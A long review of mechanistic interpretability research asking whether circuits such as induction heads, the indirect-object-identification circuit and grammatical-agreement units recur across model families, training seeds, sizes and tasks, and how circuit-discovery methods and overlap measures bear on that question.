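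The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, adds information about the preceding token to each token's residual stream, so the stream of the first "leys" records that "urs" came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to attend from the current "urs" to the first "leys". It then copies "leys" to the current position and raises its score as the next prediction.

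The same rule works for any pair of tokens, even a random pair that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) therefore identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's score. The rule can also mislead a model. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models with induction heads were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

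### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. They measured this by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error, and stayed there. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the models' overall error curves.

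One-layer models never formed induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. When the team changed the architecture so that heads could use the preceding token directly, one-layer models became good at in-context learning, and larger models did so earlier in training. In small models without MLP neurons, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. These results are strong evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models. The team proposed that the same is true of the largest models, but had only correlational evidence for this, with no ablations and only about 15 snapshots from training.

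Later work has confirmed that induction heads are common but cast doubt on that proposal. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which build a compact representation of a task from examples in the prompt, such as pairs of words and their opposites. They gave each model ten examples of a task and tested it on an eleventh. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt accuracy no more than ablating random heads, as long as the strongest function vector heads were left intact. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

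The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in most of the larger models on a version of Olsson and colleagues' measure, though the gap shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads began as induction heads during training, but that no induction heads began as function vector heads. A researcher can therefore expect to find induction heads in a new model, but can't assume they will matter as much as they did in the previous one.

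The timing of induction circuit formation also varies between families. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Induction circuits formed within roughly the first 2% of training in all three. They formed by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and at about 23 billion in OLMo. OLMoE already had them in its first public snapshot, at 20 billion tokens.

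The circuit's induction heads also changed during training, and the set present when the circuit formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third. Some early heads came to attend mostly to the first token of the text and stopped contributing. Others came to detect repeated tokens, and the model still depended on them.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time induction heads take to appear grows with the square of the context length, so they would take about four times as long if the context length doubled. This theoretical analysis covers a simplified transformer and a minimal task, and nobody has shown that it explains the differences between model families.

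### What counts as the same circuit

Researchers who report the "same" circuit in two models can't mean the same numbered heads, because the heads in a layer, like its neurons, have no natural order. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes other ways in which two circuits could correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job, so that ablating either has similar effects.
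- **Development:** they form at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relations:** their parts connect to each other, and to the rest of the model, in similar ways.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights.

Induction heads do well on the first four criteria. In a later essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott knew of no tests of the fifth. Sharing a function is the minimum criterion, but it helps an investigator least because it doesn't show where to look for the circuit or what steps it carries out.

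Trott compared the development and position of previous-token heads across nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In nearly all of these runs, the heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, they appeared somewhat earlier and became more specialised. Their positions varied much more than their timing, both between seeds and between model sizes. The study measured only where heads attend, so it doesn't establish what the models use them for.

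Even models that differ only in their random seed can have rather different attention heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of 26 small GPT-like designs, the largest with 124 million parameters. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was close to 1 in the most stable layer but about 0.7 in one of the middle layers. Heads matched less closely in deeper models and on longer prompts.

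The instability of attention heads across training seeds is a problem for circuit research because, in the deeper layers, the least stable heads tended to be the more important ones. Training with weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable. The residual stream was also much more stable than the heads, which suggests that models trained from different seeds carry similar information but divide the work differently among their heads. A difference between two model families is therefore weak evidence that the families differ unless it is larger than the difference between two seeds of the same model.

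### One family, many sizes

The most encouraging evidence comes from the Pythia models, which all trained on the same data. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at snapshots throughout 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, choosing a pronoun that matches a name, completing a range of years, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

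The Pythia circuit for IOI works in three steps. Induction heads and other heads that detect repeated tokens signal that "John" has appeared twice. A second group of heads uses this signal to direct attention away from "John". Finally, name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the end, and copy suppression heads lower the score of "John".

Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. One head in Pythia-160M became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. When the model's main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost that role late in training, another head took over. But the three steps stayed the same. At each step, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect came from the heads their account predicted. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

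This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the components that carry it out change, and that researchers can study it first in a small model, although they would still have to find the heads again in a larger one. Larger models also had larger circuits, with correlations between circuit size and model size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. The steps differed slightly too. Pythia-160M doesn't use the heads that specialise in detecting duplicates, although larger models do.

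Tigges and colleagues checked the algorithm's stability on only one task, IOI. All four tasks are easy enough that most of the models eventually performed them equally well. The team thought it very possible that harder tasks, which can have many solutions, would show a different pattern.

### Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen

Circuits match less closely across model families than within one. In the original IOI circuit, found in GPT-2, copy suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name, but in Pythia they help. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a larger difference in how models compare numbers. GPT-2 Small relies mainly on two attention heads, while Pythia-160M, which is about the same size, uses five heads and a group of MLP layers. Those MLP layers also help Pythia make verbs agree with their subjects, so the two circuits differ in what they share with other tasks as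 well as in their components.

Even induction circuits can be organised very differently across model families. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many heads had to be ablated to do 80% of the possible damage to a model's performance on repeated random tokens. It took 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but only two to six in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The gap was smaller for IOI, which took two to five heads in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5, and largest for recalling facts that all the models in a family knew, which took 50 to 135 heads in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5.

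Venkatesh attributes the difference between Qwen and Pythia to their attention heads. Groups of heads in Qwen share some of their parts to save memory, while each head in Pythia has its own. If this explanation is right, it would be good news for interpretability, because many deployed models now use the shared design. But the two families also differ in their data and training methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that separating these causes would require training matched models.

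The counts may also exaggerate how simple Qwen's circuits are. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six heads share each set of keys and values, so one ablation can disrupt all six. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first attention layer. A head that early may supply something general that much of the model needs, so removing it could disrupt many other tasks too.

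Other tests suggest that families differ but don't explain why. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) scored every attention head in a Llama, a Mistral, a Qwen and a Gemma model on how strongly it shows the attention pattern of an induction head. The average score was highest in Mistral and lowest in Qwen, possibly because Qwen concentrates induction in a few heads. Training to follow instructions raised the scores in Gemma, lowered them in Llama and Mistral, and hardly changed them in Qwen.

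Whether researchers find a circuit also depends on the test they use. Venkatesh found no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M, although Tigges and colleagues had identified induction heads as part of the model's IOI circuit.

### A language model without attention

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) makes a more demanding comparison, between Pythia-160M and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Mamba has no attention heads. It reads text one token at a time and updates a running state with each token. A short convolution mixes information from the last few tokens before it enters the state. Both models learned from the same text, split into the same tokens.

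The team first compared features by training sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and finding, for each Pythia feature, the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely. The average correlation was 0.74. The same comparison gave 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did.

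This control makes the result much more convincing than a score of 0.74 alone would be. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth in both models. But several Pythia features could share one Mamba partner, which makes high scores easier to achieve. The best matches were also mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, and features for more complex patterns usually matched less well.

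Wang and colleagues used activation patching to trace how Mamba copies repeated text. The copying happens mostly in layer 17 of 24. When "Dursleys" first appears, for example, the convolution combines the tokens "urs" and "leys" and writes the pair into the running state. When "urs" appears again, the model uses it to retrieve "leys". The researchers conclude that Mamba and Transformers use the same algorithm, which stores each token with the one before it and retrieves it when that earlier token reappears.

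A transformer combines the two tokens at the position of "leys", but Mamba does so one position later, when it reads the next token. Nothing in Mamba's design seems to require this delay, and the team doesn't know why it happens. An investigator who knew the transformer circuit would know what to look for in Mamba but would look one token too early. The comparison was also qualitative, with no score for the circuits' similarity.

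### Comparing numbers in six models

Different models may be especially likely to share a circuit for copying, since there aren't many sensible ways to copy. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) chose a task with less obvious steps. They asked six models from three families questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", and every model answered at least 98% correctly. They then swapped the two numbers and used activation patching to measure how far each attention head could move the answer back towards the original one, with a score of 1 meaning complete restoration.

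| Model | Layers | Layer of top head | Top head's score | Next head's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In all four Qwen models, one or two heads about three-fifths to two-thirds of the way through the model seemed to produce the answer. The two main directions of variation in the residual stream separated "yes" questions from "no" questions after that point but not before it. In Qwen2.5-3B, an earlier head feeds both main heads, which influence separate neurons for "Yes" and "No". Pushing the output of either main head along its main direction often reversed the model's answer.

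In Llama and Gemma, questions whose answer is "yes" were already distinguishable from those whose answer is "no" before the highest-scoring head. That head therefore seems to pass on or strengthen an answer computed by other components. Bhardia and colleagues could not find a small set of responsible heads in either model and concluded that the computation is spread more widely.

The evidence for agreement within Qwen is stronger than the evidence for a contrast with the other families. Llama's top head stands out from the next one more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's does, so the scores alone don't show that Llama's computation is more spread out. The test for when the answer appears covered only two directions, so it could have missed an earlier signal in Qwen along a third. Size is unlikely to explain the contrast, though, because Qwen2.5-7B is almost as large as the Llama model.

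The agreement within Qwen covers two generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so explaining one generation could help researchers explain the next.

### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

All these comparisons require someone to work out what each circuit does and then judge whether the accounts match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that avoids this. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Two models pass if they have equivalent interpretations, even if nobody can say what those interpretations are.

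Nobody can list every model that implements an algorithm, so the test uses a sample. Researchers make several variants of each of the two models by altering components that don't affect its performance on the task, so each variant should still use the same algorithm as its original. They then check whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of a variant of the other model. The distance between two sets of representations depends on how well a linear map can turn one into the other.

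If the models use different algorithms, variants of the same model should nearly always be closer. If they use the same algorithm, it should be a coin toss. Each round makes two comparisons, one starting from each model, and the final score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Here n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons in which variants of the same model were closer. Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If variants of the same model are closer in 19 of them, congruity is 0.1, and the algorithms are probably different. If they are closer in 11, congruity is 0.9.

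Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They converted each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so congruity also seems to reflect degrees of similarity.

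Sun and Toneva then applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. These results agree with the circuits earlier researchers traced by hand. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-2.8B is equivalent to Pythia-160M on this task, so interpreting the smaller model would be enough.

That conclusion is a little too strong for predicting what happens when parts of the larger model fail, since Pythia-160M lacks the duplicate-detecting heads that Tigges and colleagues found in larger models. The test also saves less work than it seems to, because although it doesn't require an interpretation, it requires knowing which components are outside the circuit. For IOI, Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier studies. A few pairs of models from different families also scored unexpectedly high, and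 Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

### Where circuits carry over

Circuits carry over best between models of the same family. A researcher who has explained how a small Pythia model solves indirect object identification (IOI), or how one Qwen model compares numbers, can reasonably expect the same main steps in other models of that family. They would still need to locate the attention heads and check whether the circuit has additional parts.

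The circuits most likely to be shared across families perform simple operations on tokens, such as attending to the previous token or copying a repeated sequence. Trott suggests that this is because these operations work directly on the tokens a model receives and help it predict the next one. Training therefore strongly favors learning them early in almost any language model. Comparing two numbers helps with far fewer predictions, and a model can do it in more ways.

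For other circuits, an explanation from one model family is a hypothesis about another. It may still save time, because a researcher who knows the GPT-2 circuit for IOI will think to look for name movers and copy suppression in Pythia. But copy suppression has opposite effects on the answer in the two models, so it would be wrong to assume that it does the same job in both.

These conclusions come from a handful of tasks, nearly all of which have a one-word answer that can be scored automatically. Researchers chose most of the tasks because small models can do them. None of the comparisons covers how models write a program, plan a series of actions or decide whether to deceive someone.

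The models compared are also small, the largest in any comparison between families being Gemma 2 9B, with 9 billion parameters. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their frontier models, but Olsson and colleagues mentioned models with up to trillions of parameters in 2022, and a model with one trillion is over 100 times as large as Gemma 2 9B. The results within the Pythia family cover a 40-fold range of sizes, which gives some reason to expect simple circuits to persist in larger models, but much less reason to expect the circuits behind a frontier model's most advanced abilities to resemble those of its competitors.

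## Does one circuit serve many tasks and inputs within a model?

Explaining a circuit is more worthwhile if the model uses it for more than one task. Some attention heads seem to do the same job in several tasks, and models use some of the same circuitry for grammar in different languages. But automated searches often find different circuits for different examples of the same task. It is hard to tell whether the model uses different mechanisms for those examples or the searches found different parts of one mechanism.

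### Names and colours

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model should complete "Matthew and Robert were at school, and Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared this task with Colored Objects, in which the model reads, for example, a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must then give the pencil's colour. Both tasks require the model to copy one of several candidates from the text, but they have little else in common.

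Merullo and colleagues used a form of activation patching to trace both circuits in GPT-2 Medium. Both circuits begin and end like the Pythia circuit for IOI, with heads that detect a repeated word ("Robert" or "pencil") and mover heads that copy the answer. The middle step differs. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects, other heads steer them toward the colour of the object in the question. Together, the two circuits contain 32 attention heads, 25 of which belong to both.

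The team also tested whether the inhibition heads would work on colours. GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. The team forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7%.

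The researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend, which makes that increase less impressive. Unsurprisingly, changing only the score-lowering head raised accuracy to 78.1%. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. According to the explanation of IOI, inhibition heads turn mover heads away from whatever the inhibition heads attend to, and the mover heads did attend less to the wrong colours. These two groups of heads therefore seem to interact in the same way whether the candidates are names or colours.

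Other tasks share less of the circuit. When GPT-2 Medium completes "The capital of France is", four of the seven heads that supply the city are mover heads from the other two tasks, but MLP layers do much of the earlier computation. When it completes a range of years with a later year, only three of the 18 components it uses also belong to the IOI circuit. This low overlap shows that two tasks don't automatically share most of their heads, which makes the 25 shared heads more meaningful.

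The overlap also shrank in a larger model. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer for each task, IOI and Colored Objects. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the XL heads still worked as mover heads in both tasks, so a researcher would know to look for mover heads but not which ones each task depends on.

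### Grammar in many languages

English requires certain words to agree, such as a subject and its verb ("the men are", not "the men is") or a determiner and its noun ("these books", not "this books"). *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, it identified the 1% of units in the residual stream whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of these units with each other on average, but only 6% to 8% with phenomena that don't involve agreement.

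Ablating the units identified for a phenomenon reduced accuracy on it by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model. This suggests that the units matter for their own phenomenon, but the claim that different kinds of agreement share a mechanism is based on the overlap between their units. A stronger test of that claim would ablate the units for one kind of agreement and measure accuracy on another.

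The team also compared subject-verb agreement in 57 languages and found that languages with more similar structures share more units. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared attention heads in 29 languages, using six models from five families. The researchers asked each model to conjugate verbs and patched one head at a time between prompts with different pronouns. This gave them a map of how much each head mattered for each language.

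Languages whose verbs change with the subject had maps more similar to each other than to those of languages like Chinese, whose verbs do not. Present-tense English verbs usually change only after "he", "she" or "it", and in those cases the English map came closer to the maps for languages with richer conjugation. The shared heads also attended to similar parts of the prompt. Patching provides causal evidence for each map, but the comparison between languages is correlational.

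A more direct test is to learn an intervention in one language and apply it in another. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, did this with 15 languages and four models of up to 3.4 billion parameters. They trained a direction *a* in the residual stream that controls, for example, whether the model treats a subject as singular or plural. The intervention is

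new activations = b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here *b* holds the activations for "the man near the cabinet", and *s* holds those for "the men near the cabinet". The formula replaces *b*'s component along *a* with that of *s* and leaves the rest of *b* unchanged. If *a* encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, the model should now prefer "are" to "is". The team then applied a direction learned from English to sentences in Italian, Bulgarian and other languages.

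The directions worked across languages for subject-verb agreement, for matching "he" or "she" to a name, and for sentences like "I know what she saw". In all four models, they worked significantly better across languages than on unrelated words or a different construction. They worked less well between languages with less similar syntax. This is good evidence that the later parts of these models use some of the same grammatical information whatever the language. Different heads may have produced that information in different languages, though the maps from Gidi and colleagues make it plausible that some heads were shared.

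### Recombining patterns of activity

A network can also reuse a pattern in how its activity changes over time. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) calls such patterns dynamical motifs. They are examples of reuse more than of wiring motifs, because the same network produces the pattern in several tasks.

*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes a set of 15 tasks that researchers use to study whether one circuit serves many tasks. One part of the input specifies the task, and the rest stays constant within each phase of a trial, such as a delay. Researchers can therefore find the network's fixed points in each phase (the states it would stay in if the input did not change) and compare them between tasks.

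*Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* uses four related tasks that show why reuse would help. In one, the network sees an angle, remembers it after it disappears, and then reports it. In another, it reports the opposite direction. A network could store the angle the same way in both tasks and change only the response. These tasks obviously share a step, but it is much less clear which steps writing an essay shares with fixing a program.

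### How software finds and compares circuits

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time, so researchers increasingly use software that scores every connection, or edge, between components. Activation patching would need a separate run for each edge, and a model may have a million of them. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates all the scores together. As Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, explain, it multiplies the difference in activation between two inputs by a gradient, which measures how much the answer would change if the activation changed slightly:

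score ≈ (original activation − altered activation) × average gradient

The method averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs because the gradient at a single point can be unrepresentative. For example, if an activation is 3 for the original input and 1 for the altered one, and the gradients at five points between them are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the average gradient is 0.2 and the score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Using only the first point would give a score of 0.

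The software usually averages each edge's score over all examples of a task and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Researchers then ablate the other edges and measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model does and 0 if it does no better than a model with every edge ablated.

To compare two circuits, researchers often use Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

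J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have ten edges each and share six, they have 14 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. The circuits for IOI and Colored Objects share 25 of their 32 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.78. Two circuits that each contained a random 5% of a model's edges would have an overlap of only about 0.03.

### One task, several circuits

Averaging over a task's examples assumes that the model handles them all the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this assumption by combining arithmetic with entity binding, in which a model reads what several boxes contain and has to recall the contents of one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic but −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored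 0.92 and 0.70, respectively. Nearly all its edges came from the two separate circuits, so a faithful circuit can be two mechanisms joined together.

The team then made variants of single tasks, for example by adding a third person to IOI or asking about a different box. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on a related variant.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
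|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item but only 0.27 on the eighth. However, 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe one task. A transfer also counted as a failure if the loss exceeded the estimated noise, even when the circuit still worked fairly well.

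Jaccard overlap predicted these results poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither, so overlap alone could not separate the first two groups.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by their edge scores before searching for circuits. This mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the groups did not consistently show more structure than random groups.

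### Different circuits, same mechanism

Circuits can also look different when the model is doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters copy repeated sequences, the task that induction heads perform. They divided words into four bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed set. Their software removed, one by one, edges whose removal barely changed the output. Three runs for each set of words in each model produced 75 circuits.

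In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37. Repeated runs on the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so almost all of the difference between circuits came from the search itself rather than from separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

The team then took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. If the extra edges for rare words were specialized, they should have helped mainly with rare words. But in the largest model, adding a band's own edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as a full circuit. In these same models, copying internal activations from one band to another made the model give the first band's answer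 at least 94% of the time.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. The network had to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six networks, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. The tests detected this difference, since edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

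The circuits probably differ because of redundancy. If a model can move the same information along several routes, the software can remove any one of them without much effect, and small differences between examples may determine which one it keeps.

These results conflict less with those of Rai and colleagues than the titles suggest. Both teams found that copying circuits transfer well. Rai and colleagues varied the sentence structure, difficulty and position of the answer. Those changes are more likely to require different steps than a change from common words to rare ones. They also tested whether circuits worked on other variants, rather than relying on overlap alone.

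But their 86 one-way transfers are hard to interpret, because some could result from differences in circuit size. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that in the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits from more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. They attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words, since they found no separate mechanism in their other tests. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence that a model can solve one task in several ways.

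### Circuits that belong to no particular task

Two tasks may share a component only because almost every task needs it. Li and Subramani tested for this using six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They checked whether each circuit is consistent, meaning the same parts recur across a task's examples, and whether it is specific, meaning ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other circuits does.

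They first divided the models into attention heads and whole MLP blocks, then into individual MLP neurons. The table gives their results for EAP-IG.

| Parts of the circuit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half the examples (median) | Extra damage from ablating a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

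At the coarser level, ablating another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share it without using the same neurons. Addition was an exception. Ablating the parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

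The neuron circuits were specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Different neurons may be able to do the same job, which might explain some of this. Sparse autoencoder features, which might have combined the advantages of both levels, behaved much like neurons in a preliminary test on one Gemma model.

The choice of method affected circuit overlap more than the choice of task did. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for circuits that EAP-IG and another method found for the same task. High overlap may therefore partly reflect the kinds of components a method tends to select.

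Merullo and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this problem because they compared attention heads, not MLP blocks, and found little overlap with the task about years. They also changed what the shared heads did and correctly predicted the effect on other heads.

### When several explanations pass the same test

A method is identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics, if its criteria leave only one valid explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) checked for this in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

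A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or it could check whether either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" is true. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within one network that could each compute XOR perfectly alone. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

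They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could be carrying them out. They found 159 matches that passed every intervention test, including at least one for each algorithm, so passing the tests did not establish which algorithm the network used.

The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of explanations that began with a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the decrease levelled off after four functions. This offers some hope for language models, which have to perform many tasks with the same components.

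XOR on two inputs is an extreme case because it has only four basic input combinations, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Language models can be tested on far more varied inputs, but they also have far more possible circuits. The Pythia results suggest that many circuits can pass the same tests in language models too, though they seem to be versions of one mechanism rather than competing algorithms.

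Méloux and colleagues note that having several explanations may be acceptable if they predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. But having several explanations makes comparing one circuit per task an unreliable test of reuse, because two tasks could share a mechanism even if the software returned a different circuit for each.

### Which claims of reuse have causal support

The best-supported claims are narrow. In GPT-2 Medium, inhibition and mover heads work together in the same way on names and colours. Several multilingual models each use some of the same directions for grammar in different languages. Pythia models copy rare and common words by what appears to be one mechanism. In each case, researchers showed that something they had learned in one setting also worked in another.

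Different kinds of agreement in English plausibly share a mechanism, but the evidence for this is still only that they involve overlapping units. Languages may also share a whole agreement circuit, though shared directions and similar maps of heads are not enough to show it. Researchers could test both claims by ablating or patching the parts found for one kind of agreement or one language and measuring the effect on another.

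Overlap between large components is the weakest evidence, since unrelated tasks often share MLP blocks. Low overlap is not good evidence against reuse either.

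## How much of a large model can recurring parts explain?

A circuit can serve many tasks and still account for very little of what a model does. Almost every language model has induction heads, which copy repeated text, but such copying is a small part of using language. Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can account for with the parts they have explained. It has been low in language models, and researchers usually attributed this to superposition. In late 2026 several researchers argued that this was wrong, at least for neurons.

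### How superposition could hide motifs

Olah wrote in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024 that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem. Superposition makes single neurons hard to describe, and it would also obscure the connections that make up a motif.

Another note in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes how this happens in a one-layer language model. Features share directions in the MLP layer and then, more densely, in the residual stream that leads to the output. The calculated weights between features and possible next tokens should therefore include interference weights, which are apparent connections caused by the overlap.

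Suppose a residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and holds 10,000 features in random directions. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so a neuron that reads one feature with a weight of 1 will appear to read each of the others with a weight of roughly 0.03 or −0.03. The model can still work despite this because most features are inactive at any moment. Here a researcher could still identify the real connection by its size, but if the real connections were weak too, a search for repeated patterns would mostly find noise.

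Sparse autoencoders were meant to solve this problem. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Cammarata recounts that the transformer's neurons were much less interpretable, with the median neuron scoring 0 out of 14. He adds that a project he started at OpenAI the same year could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

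### What circuit tracing could explain

In 2025 Anthropic published two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that used learned features to follow a model's computation from prompt to answer. The researchers trained a sparse-feature substitute for the MLP layers. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others.

One prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas leading to features for Austin, although the prompt never mentioned Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

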